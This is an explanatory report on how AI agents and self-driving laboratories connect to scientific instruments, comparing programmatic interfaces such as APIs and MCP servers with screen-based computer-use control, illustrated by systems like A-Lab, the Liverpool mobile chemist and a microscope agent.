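# AI agents and laboratory instruments: control through programmatic interfaces and through the screen

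## How does software control a laboratory instrument?

A laboratory instrument is a machine, such as a balance, pump, microscope or spectrometer, that measures a physical sample or does something to it. Most modern instruments contain electronics that take commands from a computer, and in most laboratories a person gives those commands by clicking through the manufacturer's software. A program can also give them through an application programming interface (API), a documented set of commands through which one program controls another program or a device. Alternatively, it can operate the graphical user interface (GUI), which consists of the windows, buttons, sliders and live images that a person would use.

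Researchers now let AI agents control instruments through both programmatic interfaces and the screen. An agent is a large language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing an action and using the result to choose the next. Which route an agent can use depends on how the manufacturer built the instrument's software.

### From the screen down to the motor

An ultraviolet-visible (UV-vis) spectrophotometer, for example, sends light through a liquid one wavelength at a time and measures how much passes through. The top layer of its software is the GUI, which has text fields for the wavelengths, a Start button and a graph that grows as the scan runs. Behind the GUI, the manufacturer's control program holds the settings, puts the steps in order, collects the readings and writes the data file.

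The next layer down is the driver, software that translates a general command ("go to 500 nm") into the bytes that this model of instrument accepts. The bytes travel down one of many kinds of cable. *UniLabOS* (2025), which describes an operating system for automated laboratories, lists the old RS-232 and GPIB connections alongside USB, Ethernet and proprietary protocols, often used in the same room. The firmware, which is the software inside the instrument's electronics, reads the bytes, works out how far to turn a motor and times the sensor. At the bottom, the motor turns a grating that selects the wavelength, a detector converts the light into an electrical signal, and the reading travels back up through the same layers.

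The messages can be very plain. *Using old laboratory equipment with modern Web-of-Things standards* (McDermott, Kotar and colleagues, 2024) describes a syringe pump that starts when it receives the characters 00RUN followed by a carriage return. The two zeros are the pump's address, needed when several pumps share one cable, and RUN is the command. The pump replies with a prompt that shows whether it is running or stopped.

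Programmers who write their own control software divide the work in much the same way. *Lab::Measurement* (2018), a Perl framework, has three layers. The connection layer sends and receives messages over any of several cable types, the instrument layer holds the commands for each model, and the sweep layer steps a setting through a range and records the result. The Qudi software, which *Optically detected magnetic resonance with an open source platform* (2022) extends, also keeps a separate piece of code for each instrument. That code may call the manufacturer's driver, and it may need changes to work with a slightly different model.

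A GUI may not offer every function that the layers beneath it support. *Modular multi-axis stepper motor driver with remote control for use in microscopy* (2025) describes a motor controller whose GUI omits a few "sensitive" commands to prevent users from triggering them by accident. One of these starts homing, which drives the stage to its reference position. Users have to send the omitted commands directly.

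### Where a programmatic interface enters

Manufacturers can provide an API at almost any of these layers. The syringe pump's API is at the firmware layer. Its manual lists the commands, so any program that can write to the serial port can run the pump. Other manufacturers supply a software library at the driver level, and some provide access only through the control program. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (dos Reis and Dravid, 2026) points out that most microscope makers' APIs load only inside the running acquisition program, so an outside program needs a go-between to reach them.

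The same instrument can be controlled in several ways. *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs in the Development of Self-Driving Laboratories* (Kitchin, 2025) describes Claude-Light, a small teaching instrument that Kitchin built, which consists of a coloured lamp with a light sensor beside it. A student can control it by filling in a form in a web browser, requesting a web address that contains three brightness values, or running three lines of Python.

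An instrument's API may also cover only some of its functions, so it is worth checking which ones. *A Self-Driving Lab for Nano- and Advanced Materials Synthesis* (Zaki, Prinz and Ruehle, 2025) describes a plate reader (an instrument that measures many small samples on one plate) whose API can report its status and start a measurement but cannot set the measurement's parameters. The parameters are stored in separate files whose format the manufacturer does not document.

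Many instruments have no programmatic interface. Some, like a hotplate with a switch, cannot communicate with a computer at all. Others communicate only with the manufacturer's own program, through closed drivers and undocumented protocols. McDermott and colleagues add that some systems encrypt the traffic or depend on a proprietary circuit board in the computer, and that a company may unlock access for a fee. In *The lab of the future is closer than you think!*, a sponsored article, Kusserow (2022) writes that vendors limit access to their software because they once had to write it from scratch and want a return on the investment. This explanation is consistent with the fees that McDermott and colleagues describe.

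Makers of cheaper equipment also usually assume that someone will be present to position the sample, set up the measurement and fetch the data, according to *Controlling and scripting laboratory hardware with open-source, intuitive interfaces* (2023). Some expensive machines are built on the same assumption. *An open-source FACS automation system for high-throughput cell biology* (Wiener, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) describes a commercial cell sorter that had no API and required about 60 interactions with its screen for every sample.

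### The loop of a self-driving laboratory

A missing API is a nuisance to a person who wants to automate one measurement. It is a bigger problem in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses, runs and interprets experiments in a loop with little human handling. People often describe the loop in four steps:

- **Design:** software picks the next experiment, for instance a temperature and a concentration.
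- **Make:** pumps, heaters and robot arms prepare the sample.
- **Test:** instruments measure it.
- **Analyse:** software turns the raw measurements into a result and updates its model of the problem, which then informs the next design.

These laboratories differ from ordinary automation because they use the analysis of results to design the next experiments. *ChemOS*, an early account of software for such laboratories, contrasts them with combinatorial chemistry, in which researchers fix the whole series of experiments before the first one starts. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (2023) also applies the term to semi-automated platforms, provided they process their own results and use them to guide later experiments.

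For the loop to run without a person, software has to control every device in it. The "make" step is synthesis, and the "test" step is characterisation, which measures what the sample consists of and how it is structured, for example by microscopy or spectroscopy. A synthesis step such as "add 5 ml, heat to 60 °C, stir for an hour" is complete as a written instruction, but a characterisation step often isn't. *Owl-AuraID 1.0* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators decide what to do next by looking at live images, previews of spectra and panels of settings, inside closed software that differs between vendors.

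Deng and colleagues have a reason to stress this difference, because they are presenting a system that works through the screen. But Zaki and colleagues also ran into it while building a laboratory mostly around APIs. They could choose their synthesis hardware partly for its software interfaces. But they found no instrument for measuring the size and surface charge of nanoparticles that both met their measurement needs and gave a program full control, so they fell back on software that imitates key presses and mouse clicks.

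### Agents, tool calls and computer use

A self-driving laboratory does not need a language model. According to *IvoryOS*, many use a statistical method such as Bayesian optimisation to suggest the next conditions, and hand-written scripts to run the hardware. A language-model agent can instead start from a goal in ordinary language and work out the steps itself.

A language model only produces text, so something else has to act on that text. This is usually done through a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with stated parameters. Kitchin describes five steps. A program sends the model the user's request and a description of each available function. The model responds with the name of a function and values for its parameters. The program runs the function and collects the result. It then passes the result back to the model. The model writes its answer or, in an agent,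 makes another call. The model never communicates with the instrument directly; an ordinary program does, and it can run only the functions it has been given.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for offering such functions. According to *LAP* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software, in December 2025. Under the MCP specification, a server (here, a program attached to the instrument) supplies a list of tools on request. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which formally defines the parameters it accepts. The agent's program then calls a tool and receives a result or an error. If the error concerns a bad value, such as a date in the wrong format, the agent can correct the value and try again.

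MCP was not designed for instruments. Zhu and colleagues note that an instrument has a physical state, needs exclusive use while it runs, may take hours, and produces numbers that mean little without units, a calibration and an uncertainty. An MCP schema can express some of this, though Zhu and colleagues claim it can express none. For example, the schemas in dos Reis and Dravid's microscope server include units and permitted ranges, such as an exposure between 0.001 and 60 seconds. But the protocol does not require an author to include them.

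A computer-use agent reads screenshots and acts by mouse and keyboard. It also uses tool calls, but the tools are generic. For example, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation lists 17, including tools to take a screenshot, click at a given point, type text and wait. The agent specifies the point in pixels, measured from the top left corner of the screenshot. None of these tools is specific to spectroscopy, so the agent has to infer what each button does from the screenshot.

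### One absorption scan, done both ways

Suppose a chemist wants the absorption of a dye from 300 to 800 nm. The instrument compares the light that passes through the sample, *S*, with the light that passes through a blank containing only solvent, *B*. The absorbance at each wavelength is

*A* = −log₁₀(*S*/*B*)

so an absorbance of 1 means that the dye lets through a tenth of the light. The measurement of the blank across the whole range is the baseline.

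With a suitable API, the scan could be one function call. The names here are invented, but the form is typical:

```
scan_absorbance(start_nm=300.0, stop_nm=800.0, interval_nm=1.0,
                averaging_time_s=0.1, baseline="solvent_01",
                sample_name="dye_1")
```

The first four parameters must be numbers and the last two must be text, so a call with "blue" as its starting wavelength would fail before anything moved. If the instrument's range were 190 to 900 nm, the schema could also reject a wavelength of 100 nm. At a tenth of a second per nanometre, the scan takes about 50 seconds, and the function returns 501 pairs of wavelength and absorbance. An earlier call would have recorded the baseline.

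On the screen, the same scan is a procedure. Rivas Ruiz (2020), in *Use of the Cary 300 UV-Vis Spectrophotometer*, wrote one for users at the University of Reading. Shortened, and with this example's values filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Double-click the Scan icon. Check that the window reads "Online" and that the traffic light on the Start button is green. If it reads "Offline", close the program and open it again.
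2. Click Setup. Choose nanometres for one axis and "Abs" for the other. Type the ends of the range into the Start and Stop fields, 0.1 into Ave Time and 1 into Data Interval.
3. On the Baseline tab, select baseline correction. On the Auto Store tab, select storage with a prompt at the start. Click OK.
4. Zero the instrument with no sample in it, then click the baseline button. When the prompt appears, insert the blank, close the lid and click OK. Wait for the curve to finish, and check that the word "baseline" has appeared in red.
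5. Swap the blank for the sample, close the lid and click Start.
6. Type a file name in the Save As window and click Save. Type a sample name in the next window and click OK.
7. Watch the curve until the light turns green again.

That comes to roughly 25 clicks and text entries, plus the checks. Even entering the range requires knowing which direction the instrument scans. The University of Michigan's *Cary 50 Bio UV-Visible Spectrophotometer Procedure* gives the default on a related model as 800 to 200 nm, so a user who keeps to that direction would enter 800 in the Start field. With the function, the programmer sets the direction once. A computer-use agent would go through the same steps as the person, clicking on a field, typing a number and taking a new screenshot to check that the number was entered.

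The function call passes only the six values its author included. The Cary's Setup window also has settings for the bandwidth of the light, the beam mode and the lamps, and an agent with only this function could not read or change them. It also could not see the curve during the scan. LibreTexts' *Instructions for using the UV-Vis Spectrophotometers*, a teaching guide, has students watch the spectrum appear and adjust the dye until its highest absorbance is between about 0.2 and 1.0. An agent could apply the same rule to the returned numbers, but only after the scan had finished.

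The screen gives an agent more context than a programmatic interface does, but less exactly. It displays warnings, live readings and settings that nobody planned for, though some of them need interpreting. For instance, the word "baseline" turns grey and italic when the instrument is idling at a wavelength outside the baseline's range, but the baseline is still valid. The spectrum appears as a picture of a line, so an agent would have to export the data and open the file to get the 501 values.

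The same instrument can also allow both kinds of control, through code and through the screen. According to Rivas Ruiz, the Cary software includes a scripting language, similar to BASIC, that lets users write their own routines to set up the instrument and collect data. A programmer could use it to write something like the function above, although most people operate the instrument only by clicking.

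Neither version handles the physical preparation. The lamps need about half an hour to warm up, the clear sides of the cuvette (the small container that holds the liquid) have to face the beam, and a person or machine has to replace the blank with the dye. If the blank stays in by mistake, the function returns 501 values close to zero and the screen shows a flat line.

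## How do self-driving laboratories connect to their instruments today?

Most self-driving laboratories control their instruments through programmatic interfaces. Engineers have to prepare these one device at a time, and the preparation can take much longer than the experiments that follow. For example, *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* (Dai, Vijayakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) describes a laboratory at the University of Liverpool that took more than a year to develop and debug, and then ran autonomously for three or four days at a time.

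Much of that work goes into making each device reliable, because the chance of failure grows with each device an experiment uses. If an experiment uses ten devices that each work 99% of the time, and failures are independent, it succeeds only about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

### The early systems

*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, July 2020) describes an earlier Liverpool laboratory, where a robot arm on a wheeled base moved around the room to look for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The robot performed 688 experiments in eight days. A statistical search algorithm chose each batch, and the best mixtures were six times as active as the starting ones.

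Burger and colleagues had to automate a good deal of both the researcher's work and the instruments, although they described their approach as "automating the researcher rather than the instruments". Their robot carried vials between stations and loaded them, while a central program sent commands to the stations. They built their own liquid dispensers from industrial pumps and Arduinos (small programmable circuit boards). They also designed a machine to fill vials with nitrogen and cap them, because they could not find a commercial one.

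The robot's base could drive to within 10 mm of its target, which is too coarse for placing a vial, so at each station the arm touched a fixed cube at six points to locate the station to within 0.12 mm. The team also logged every error and used the log to improve the system. Between May and July 2019, the error rate fell from 1.5% of samples to about 0.5%.

The mobile chemist did not use a language model. Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues published in 2023, was one of the first systems to put one in charge of experiments. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools*, describes a planner with four commands:

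- **GOOGLE** searches the web.
- **PYTHON** runs code.
- **DOCUMENTATION** looks up how to use the equipment.
- **EXPERIMENT** passes a procedure to the automated hardware.

Ordinary software interprets and executes the procedure, then sends the results back to the planner, which chooses its next command. Coscientist used this loop to plan and run palladium-catalysed cross-couplings, a common way of joining two organic molecules.

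The DOCUMENTATION command lets the planner use an interface that nobody has explained to it in advance, as long as the interface exists and someone has documented it. Zhu and colleagues object that the model has to work through the manufacturer's documentation for every new instrument, so its success depends on how well that documentation is written.

ChemCrow, also from 2023, gave the language model GPT-4 a set of 18 expert-designed tools. The ones Zhu and colleagues list are software for literature search, safety checks and retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to possible ingredients), although they describe ChemCrow as a system that reasons over many instruments. ChemCrow is therefore better evidence about connecting a model to programs than about connecting it to equipment. The work was similar, though, because each tool needed its own wrapper.

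A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, is the best documented of these systems. It makes inorganic powders by mixing and heating other powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that A-Lab made 36 of 57 target compounds in 17 days.

Those are corrected figures. Some accounts, such as the review *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still give the original 41 of 58. After other scientists questioned the results, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026), in an *Author Correction*, reclassified four successes as inconclusive and removed a compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data. They also explained that by "new" they had meant new to the platform, not necessarily to science. The dispute was about how to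 interpret the measurements, not whether A-Lab's software could reach its X-ray instrument.

### One sample's route through A-Lab

*AlabOS* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2024) describes AlabOS, the program that runs A-Lab. Before a campaign, a person loads the vials, crucibles and bottles of starting powder. A person or another program then submits an experiment as structured text, listing the samples and the tasks to perform on each. AlabOS checks the format and starts each task when the ones before it have finished.

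The table follows one sample through a typical experiment. The connections in the last column are all common. HTTP is the protocol web browsers use, a socket is a two-way link between programs over a network, SSH is a secure way to log in to another computer, and MODBUS is a protocol for industrial equipment.

| Task | What happens | How AlabOS reaches the devices |
|---|---|---|
| PowderDosing | A balance weighs out the powders, a centrifuge mixes them with ethanol for nine minutes, and a pipettor moves the slurry to a crucible, where it dries at 80 °C | HTTP |
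| Heating | A robot arm loads up to eight crucibles into a furnace, which stays at the chosen temperature for four hours | Socket and SSH (arm); MODBUS over a serial cable (furnace) |
| RecoverPowder | A dispenser drops a ceramic ball into the crucible, a shaker grinds the sample, and a second arm sifts the powder onto a holder | HTTP (dispenser and shaker); socket and SSH (arm) |
| Diffraction | The second arm loads the holder into an X-ray diffractometer, which scans it for eight minutes | Socket (diffractometer); socket and SSH (arm) |
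| Ending | AlabOS asks a person to put the sample into storage | A notification to the operator |

The diffractometer measures how strongly the powder scatters X-rays at each angle, producing a pattern that depends on the crystals in the powder. Machine-learning models compare this pattern with known and predicted structures and estimate how much of each compound is present. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, A-Lab counts the recipe as a success. Otherwise, an algorithm uses the reactions observed so far to propose a different recipe, and the loop starts again.

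Some steps needed new hardware as well as new code. The furnaces are a commercial model, but the team had to fit motorised actuators to open and close their doors. The team also designed its own ball dispenser.

AlabOS is connected to 21 devices of 12 types, and a programmer had to write a Python class (a reusable block of code) for each type. Zhu and colleagues write that it drives 28 devices of 16 types, each through a hand-written adapter. Those totals match Fei and colleagues' list, but seven of the listed entries, covering four types, have no link to any equipment. AlabOS uses these entries to keep track of things that people handle, such as furnaces loaded by hand and racks of clean sample holders.

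The count of 21 depends partly on what is considered a device. Four of the devices are quadrants of a single powder-dosing station, which Labman Automation built with the team, but the station also contains a robot arm, a balance, a centrifuge and a pipettor, none of which has its own entry. AlabOS deals with the station as a whole, so a good part of A-Lab's integration work happened before AlabOS was involved.

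### Did these laboratories use the screen?

Accounts differ on how two robotic laboratories, A-Lab and the mobile chemist, connect to their instruments. A comparison table in *Owl-AuraID*, Deng and colleagues' paper on their screen-based system, lists both under "Robotic GUI actuation". Zhu and colleagues say A-Lab uses custom adapters. The laboratories' own papers show that the "GUI" label is wrong for A-Lab and fits only one station of the mobile chemist.

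All 12 types of connected device in A-Lab, including the diffractometer, have a network or serial link. Neither Szymanski and colleagues nor Fei and colleagues describe simulated clicks or a robot touching a screen.

The mobile chemist's gas chromatograph, which separates the gases in a vial and measures the amount of hydrogen, was the exception. Burger and colleagues explain that the manufacturer's software had no programmable interface, so they automated it with software from another company, CSols, that simulated mouse clicks and keystrokes. The robot itself pressed one physical button on the instrument to move a mechanism that was blocking the sample racks.

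The other stations that processed samples took commands over serial cables. This connection let the solid dispenser send a message when it finished a dose, which can take anywhere from half a minute to three minutes, so the central program didn't have to wait for a fixed time.

In the error log for April and May 2019, the chromatograph, the only screen-driven station, accounted for 15% of the time lost to errors. The researchers blamed limitations in how they had automated its software. Liquid dispensing and capping, which used serial commands, accounted for 60%. One screen-driven station is too few to establish which route is more reliable in general, but the programmatic connection did not prevent problems with handling liquids and vials.

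### The kinds of access

A single laboratory may need several kinds of connection. In their 2024 Liverpool laboratory, Dai and colleagues used mobile robots to carry samples from a synthesis machine to instruments that human researchers also used. The only physical change to the equipment was a motorised door on the synthesis machine, but each instrument needed its own software link.

The simplest instrument to connect was the nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrometer, which helps chemists work out the structure of molecules. Its manufacturer, Bruker, distributes an official Python API for its TopSpin software, so the team could call the API directly from a program.

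An official API isn't always enough for a self-driving laboratory. *Chemspyd* (Seifrid, Strieth-Kalthoff et al., 2024) points out that many manufacturers' APIs only let a program set up a fixed procedure beforehand and examine the results afterwards. A laboratory that decides its next step from the latest measurement needs to send commands during the run.

Some manufacturers' programs can instead be scripted from outside while they are running. The microscope software Zeiss ZEN can be scripted through the Component Object Model (COM), a Windows mechanism that lets one program use another's functions. In *Zero-shot Autonomous Microscopy for Scalable and Intelligent Characterization of 2D Materials*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2025) used COM to let a GPT model control an optical microscope. They wrote Python functions that operate the microscope through ZEN and converted the functions' descriptions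 into schemas, so that the model could use tool calls to adjust the focus and exposure and move the stage. At 10× magnification, the system could scan a square centimetre in six minutes.

Programs can also communicate by exchanging files. Seifrid and colleagues used this method to work with AutoSuite, the control program for Chemspeed's robotic chemistry platforms. Their Python package, Chemspyd, writes an action's name and parameters to a shared comma-separated values (CSV) file. A routine inside AutoSuite, called the Manager, detects the file and performs the action. AutoSuite also writes its status and any results to files.

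This method is indirect, but it lets Python control individual actions without replacing the manufacturer's software. In one test, the platform prepared 48 coupling reactions under inert gas, filtered the products and injected them into an analytical instrument, with no manual steps. But every Python action needs a counterpart in the Manager, and a user has to start the Manager before running any Chemspyd code.

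Dai and colleagues also used a file to start their mass spectrometer, a Waters instrument that identifies molecules by their mass. Their program gave Waters' AutoLynx software a CSV file listing the samples, and the instrument came out of standby and measured them. They wrote separate code, based on a Waters development kit, to retrieve the data.

If the manufacturer's options are too limited, users may write and share their own drivers. PyLabRobot, an open-source Python library, covers liquid-handling robots, plate readers, pumps, scales and other equipment. It offers a single interface for each type of device, so a laboratory with a supported model doesn't have to write its own driver.

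Large X-ray facilities have gone furthest in sharing instrument-control software. Zhu and colleagues report that 26 of the 28 experimental stations at the NSLS-II facility in New York State run on two open-source packages, Bluesky and Ophyd. Ophyd represents motors and detectors as Python objects with a common interface, and Bluesky runs the scans. These facilities already shared an underlying control system, EPICS, which most chemistry laboratories don't have.

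Researchers who built or automated an apparatus themselves can add an API to its control program. Yanguas-Gil describes a reactor that deposits thin films roughly one atomic layer at a time. Its control program is written in LabVIEW, a graphical programming environment common in laboratories. The researchers kept this program and added a small Python API that communicates with it over a network socket. A language model or a conventional optimisation algorithm can then call a few defined operations without interacting with LabVIEW directly.

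A small computer wired to the device may be enough for very simple equipment. Dai and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, to turn their photoreactors on and off. The liquid pumps in the 2020 laboratory needed finer control, so an Arduino and a converter chip supplied a variable voltage that set the pump speed. A balance weighed the liquid as it arrived, and the program slowed the pump as the amount approached the target.

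### What orchestration software adds

A driver lets a program operate one device. Orchestration software coordinates many devices, assigns them to tasks and tracks the samples. AlabOS is the orchestration software for A-Lab, and Fei and colleagues explain how it works using the heating task as an example.

In AlabOS, a heating task first reserves a furnace with eight free places. It then reserves the robot arm and loads the samples. It keeps the furnace reserved but releases the arm, so other tasks can use the arm during the hours of heating. When the furnace has finished, the task reserves the arm again and unloads the samples. AlabOS rejects commands from any task that hasn't reserved the device, which prevents two tasks from sending the same arm to different places.

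AlabOS usually handles requests in order of arrival, but some have priority. For instance, removing a sample from the diffractometer should come before loading the next one, or both tasks could get stuck. AlabOS also records which of 289 positions each sample occupies. Programmers can test a new task in a simulation mode, which replaces the equipment's responses with made-up ones.

Much of the remaining work is handling errors. Programmers wrote 15 error-handling routines for the task that grinds and recovers the powder, and 76% of its errors did not end the task. Powder dosing had only one routine, and all of its errors ended the task. Handling an error often means asking a person for help, so these figures don't measure how often A-Lab recovered by itself. Fei and colleagues expected fewer tasks to fail as they added routines for problems they had not encountered during testing.

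With this software, A-Lab processed about 3,500 samples in a year and a half. Users submitted as many as 149 in one day.

IvoryOS, another orchestration program, examines a laboratory's Python drivers and generates a web page where users can build a procedure by dragging and dropping steps. A third program, ChemOS 2.0, coordinated a search for laser materials across sites in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka that produced more than 1,000 candidates, according to Zhu and colleagues.

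All of this requires devices that already have working connections. IvoryOS needs a Python driver before it can generate anything. AlabOS needs a class for each type of device and a written procedure for each task. Operators have to restart it after changing a procedure. ChemOS 2.0 uses a common laboratory standard, SiLA 2, but Zhu and colleagues say that linking the sites still took custom work that would not carry over to another laboratory.

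Orchestration software makes it easy to add an agent on top. AlabOS accepts experiments in the same format from people and from AI, so an agent doesn't need to know which furnace is free or how to communicate with it. The agent can combine existing tasks in new ways, but it can't request a measurement for which nobody has written a task.

### The position in 2026

By 2026, researchers had several established ways to connect a language model to a prepared interface. Yanguas-Gil distinguishes between complete autonomous platforms and existing instruments to which researchers have added an agent. The examples in the second group differ in how much freedom the agent has. One agent writes Python code that runs directly on the API of an atomic force microscope, which scans a surface with a fine tip. The thin-film reactor's agent can only produce a structured request, which a program translates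 into one of the reactor's defined operations. At a synchrotron, a large source of intense X-rays, agents operate an imaging station through MCP servers.

Yanguas-Gil argues that MCP lets scientists use a ready-made agent and concentrate on designing the interface to their equipment. The laboratory is still responsible for that interface and the driver beneath it.

In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues still described the link between agent and instrument as custom-made. They had a reason to emphasise the problem, since they were proposing a standard to solve it, and they overcounted A-Lab's adapters. But the laboratories' own accounts support the general point. A-Lab needed separate code for 12 types of device, and Dai and colleagues needed a different method for almost every instrument.

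Some groups are trying to make the engineering easier to copy. Robohub's *RoboChem Flex* (June 2026) reports on a modular synthesis system from Timothy Noël's group at the University of Amsterdam, which has published everything needed to build it. The system also lets a person take part in the analysis, so a laboratory could presumably start automating its synthesis before connecting its measuring instruments.

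## What does dependence on prepared interfaces stop an agent from doing?

An agent that works through programmatic interfaces can use only the instruments and functions that someone has connected for it. The gaps seem widest among measuring instruments, which the agent needs in order to find out whether an experiment worked.

### Instruments without an API

*Towards a Science Exocortex* (2024), a proposal for AI agents that assist researchers, says that agents' use of automated instruments is limited mainly by whether an external API is available. The API has to let a program both start an action and retrieve the results.

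Even common instruments can lack an API. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) describes a robotic laboratory where an agent operates pH meters and electrochemical workstations through their screens because these devices have none.

A pilot project at Carnegie Mellon University had a similar problem with a plate reader. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, the robot arm took instructions from job files in a folder, and the liquid handler accepted commands through COM, the Windows mechanism that Zeiss ZEN also uses. The plate reader could be operated only through the screen. An agent limited to programmatic interfaces could therefore have prepared the samples and moved the plate, but not measured it.

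No published survey appears to count how many laboratory instruments have an API. The closest is a 2026 survey by Cenevo, which sells software for connecting laboratories. It covered more than 110 life-science professionals, according to MLO's *Cenevo's annual survey reveals AI trends in life sciences labs*. SelectScience's *Survey highlights growing role of AI in modern life science laboratories* reports that more than half said they lacked integration among their systems. But a laboratory can lack integration even if all its instruments have APIs, so this doesn't show how many instruments have one.

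### APIs that cover part of an instrument

Microscope makers have added APIs quickly. *Rewards-based image analysis in microscopy* (Barakati, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most manufacturers had none three years earlier. The exceptions were Nion, which makes electron microscopes, and Nanonis, which makes controllers for scanning probe microscopes (microscopes that move a fine tip over a surface). By 2025, Thermo Fisher and JEOL had introduced APIs for their electron microscopes, and Nanosurf had a Python API for its scanning probe microscopes. Zeiss's optical microscopes can also be controlled from Python, as Yang and colleagues' system showed.

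However, an API may not let a program do everything an operator can. Barakati and colleagues write that official APIs for scanning probe microscopes are scarce and offer limited control and access to data. Researchers have written their own packages that fully control microscopes from Asylum Research, but the packages require custom hardware.

Electron microscope APIs have similar gaps. In *Mind the Gap*, Guinan, Salvador and colleagues (2025) draw on most of a decade of automating these microscopes. They report that most APIs now let a program adjust the optics and set the number of images, their size and how long the beam stays on each point, but that getting high-quality data this way is still a major challenge. Automatic focusing usually works only within a narrow range of settings, and the manufacturers' proprietary tools are hard to combine, so researchers have to write their own software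 even for fairly routine tasks.

Some gaps arise because the people who build an integration leave functions out. In *afspm*, Sullivan, Valdés and colleagues (2025) present a common set of commands for scanning probe microscopes from different manufacturers. The basic set covers scans, spectroscopy at a chosen point and the feedback that controls the tip's height. They left out most other functions because a typical controller has too many to cover. A person has to choose the microscope's operating mode beforehand, so an agent using the basic set could decide where to scan but could not switch modes. Users can add commands, but someone has to foresee that they will be needed.

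### The cost of each connection

Code written for one instrument often doesn't work on another of the same kind. Sullivan and colleagues note that scanning probe microscopes have no communication standard, so moving an automated experiment to another manufacturer's microscope usually requires rewriting all of the code.

Zhu and colleagues, who propose a common protocol, argue that this cost multiplies. If each of *n* agents needs its own link to each of *m* instruments, engineers have to build

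*n* × *m* links.

With a common protocol, they adapt each agent once and each instrument once, which takes

*n* + *m* links.

Connecting five agents to 20 instruments takes 100 links without the protocol and 25 with it. Each additional instrument adds five links without the protocol and one with it.

The protocol saves links only when there are several agents. A single agent needs *m* links without it and *m* + 1 with it. A-Lab, one of Zhu and colleagues' main examples, is close to this case because it has one orchestration program. It needed one adapter for each type of device, and a common protocol would not have reduced that number. It would, however, let another laboratory with the same furnace reuse A-Lab's adapter.

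The formula also treats every link as equally difficult. In *TEM Agent*, Wall, Pattison and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to an electron microscope at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory through MCP. They found the MCP layer fairly simple to design, but only because they already had Python code that controlled the microscope. Writing such code is slow and difficult because the microscope's parts come from several manufacturers, each with its own software. A protocol can reduce how often people repeat this work, but someone still has to do it once for each type of instrument.

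Most estimates of the total effort of integration come from companies that sell or promote a remedy. Anthropic, which is developing a standard driver for laboratory devices, says integrating a laboratory's hardware typically takes weeks, if not months. An early user's microscopy setup at the Janelia Research Campus previously involved seven manufacturers' programs with no shared interface.

Robert Zechlin, co-head of the laboratory software company UniteLabs, estimated in *UniteLabs is building the software layer for automated labs* (Buntz, 2026) that leading biotech companies have between five and 20 employees working on automation. He said that connecting proprietary hardware takes up more than half of their time.

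NIST, the US standards agency, has less commercial interest in the answer, although it is developing its own standards. Its *Development of Standards to Support a Modular and Autonomous Laboratory Ecosystem* calls the lack of a standardised system for autonomous materials research "a major obstacle to industrial adoption".

### Where the software runs

Even a good API may be hard for an agent to reach, because many microscopy APIs load only inside the acquisition program. dos Reis and Dravid compare software from four companies that supply electron microscopes or equipment for them:

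| Maker and software | What the maker provides | How an outside program can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Gatan DigitalMicrograph | Python inside the acquisition program | Through a plug-in running in that program |
| Thermo Fisher Velox | Python inside the acquisition program | Through a plug-in running in that program |
| JEOL TEMServer | A Python library that connects to a server | Directly, or through a relay |
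| Hitachi ExTOPE and SU-Series | COM or .NET, another Microsoft technology | Through a small extra service that translates commands |

The plug-in waits for messages from outside, turns each one into a call to the manufacturer's library and sends back the result. It also has to keep giving the acquisition program time to update its windows, or the screen would freeze.

Products from the same manufacturer can differ in the interfaces they offer. The Thermo Fisher microscope that Wall and colleagues used has a COM interface, so they didn't need a plug-in inside Velox.

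Network rules are another obstacle. Dos Reis and Dravid report that many facilities forbid outgoing connections from the computer that runs an instrument, so an agent on that computer cannot use a language model in the cloud.

Wall and colleagues used a chain of computers to connect an agent to isolated control computers. The agent program ran on a user's laptop and communicated with a cloud model. It sent tool calls to an internet-connected support computer, which passed commands to the control computers over a local network.

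In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead recommend running the agent on a computer with direct access to the instrument controls, usually on a private network, and using a language model that the institution provides or that runs locally. They base this on their work at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility in Illinois.

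Network rules that ban outgoing connections would affect computer-use agents as well as agents that use APIs, because a computer-use agent has to send screenshots to its model.

### Images that never reach the agent

A wrapper returns only what its programmer included, so it may leave out pictures an operator would use. Deng and colleagues argue that a purely command-based version of characterisation software can't fully preserve the live images and previews, though they accept that commands may be more reliable and efficient than clicking when the software is open and its interface is stable.

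Wall and colleagues' microscope agent is an example of this loss. Its image-acquisition tool saves the picture to disk and gives the model only text, including the minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the brightness. The standard deviation helps with focusing because a sharp image usually has more contrast than a blurred one. When a user asked the agent to find the highest standard deviation, it changed the focus and took images until the value fell, then went back one step.

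That worked for focusing, but a standard deviation can't show whether the microscope is pointing at the particle of interest or at a piece of dirt.

Wall and colleagues left out the images on purpose. When they tried sending whole images to the model, the agent became slower and more expensive to run, and the model interpreted unfamiliar microscope images less well than text. Those tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, so newer models may have less trouble interpreting the images.

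An API can return pictures if its programmers include them. Du and colleagues describe two methods. A tool can save the picture as an image file and return its location, or send the encoded image in its reply. In either case, the agent's program has to recognise the image and pass it to the model as a picture. If it passes the encoded data as text, the model receives a long string of meaningless characters.

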